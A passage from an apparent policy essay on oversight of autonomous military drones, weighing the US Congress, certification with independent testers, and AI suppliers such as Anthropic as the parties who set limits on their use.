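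The register might do more to improve approvals than either requirement. Officials now depend heavily on tests when deciding whether to approve a new drone. With the register, they could also see how often similar drones had nearly attacked the wrong vehicle.

Congress has a stronger claim to democratic authority than anyone else who might decide. A law is harder to weaken than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Congress can also make the Pentagon disclose information. A request in a Senate report led to the GAO review, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

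Most members of Congress are not experts on testing, and many have arms factories in their districts. They pass one defence bill a year, while AI models change every few months. The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so officials would still have to decide what is appropriate. Congress is better placed to decide who must approve a weapon and what they must disclose than to judge whether a particular drone is ready.

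The provisions may not become law. The House passed its version of the bill 216 to 212 on July 22, but the full Senate hasn't debated the committee's version since a procedural vote failed on July 14. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), staff from the two committees are negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress passes nothing before January 3, 2027. The Democrats would then write a new bill, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

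In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators might release the final text of the annual defence bill (NDAA) within days. Congress has passed the bill every year for half a century, according to the same article. It isn't clear whether the bill still includes the rules on autonomous weapons. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the plan for a new command, AUTOWARCOM, is in doubt.

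### Certification and independent testers

The Pentagon could instead refuse to buy any autonomous weapon without a certificate that it meets a written standard. A certificate for the drone might cover one version of its software, used against rocket launchers in open desert, and confirm that it wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles. Every company would face the same test, and officials couldn't quietly lower the standard for a weapon they had already paid for.

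Parts of such a scheme exist. Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research responsible for safety certification standards. The June memorandum ordered standardised test methods for national security AI within 120 days, though some of those methods may be classified. Buyers would also need to learn from earlier purchases, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends.

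Certification suits products that stay the same. Showing that the drone meets its limit requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. If testers could run 500 independent trials a day, that would take two months, so a company that updated its classifier every month would never have a certificate for its current version. Companies might also design their drones to pass the test rather than to work in the desert.

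The Pentagon has a testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is separate from the teams that develop weapons. The Senate bill would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, taking away most of the money it needs for this duty.

Outside testers, at a university or a national laboratory, would have no Pentagon career to protect, so they would be more willing to report that a favoured weapon had failed. But they would need access to secret weapons and to what the armed forces know about enemy countermeasures, and the Pentagon could withhold either. Testers paid by the manufacturer would have a different conflict of interest.

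These testers are unelected and have no special authority to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. That is a strong reason not to let them approve weapons, though it matters little if they only measure error rates. Officials could set the limit before the tests and publish as much of the result as secrecy allows. An official who approved a weapon that had failed would have to defend that choice publicly.

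### Suppliers

A supplier can also set a limit in its contract, as Anthropic tried to do for Claude. Suppliers usually know best how their products fail, and they can refuse a use before any official has considered it, but they are accountable to their owners rather than to voters.

Just Security expects contractors to describe a product's autonomy in whatever terms win the contract. Even an honest company is a poor judge of whether its own drone is fit for use, because its revenue depends on the answer.

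The June memorandum leaves suppliers much less room to impose limits. It requires agencies to ensure that, without the government's approval, no company can disable, materially change or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct before a contract must end, and asking for a restriction during negotiations doesn't disable a system.

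The government has good reason to object to a supplier being able to switch off a weapon during a battle. That reason doesn't apply to a company that declines to sell, or to one that only has to share what it knows. A contract could require the drone's maker to disclose every failure it has found and list the conditions in which it tested the software. The Army could still send the drone into a forest, but its officers would know that the maker had tested it only in deserts.
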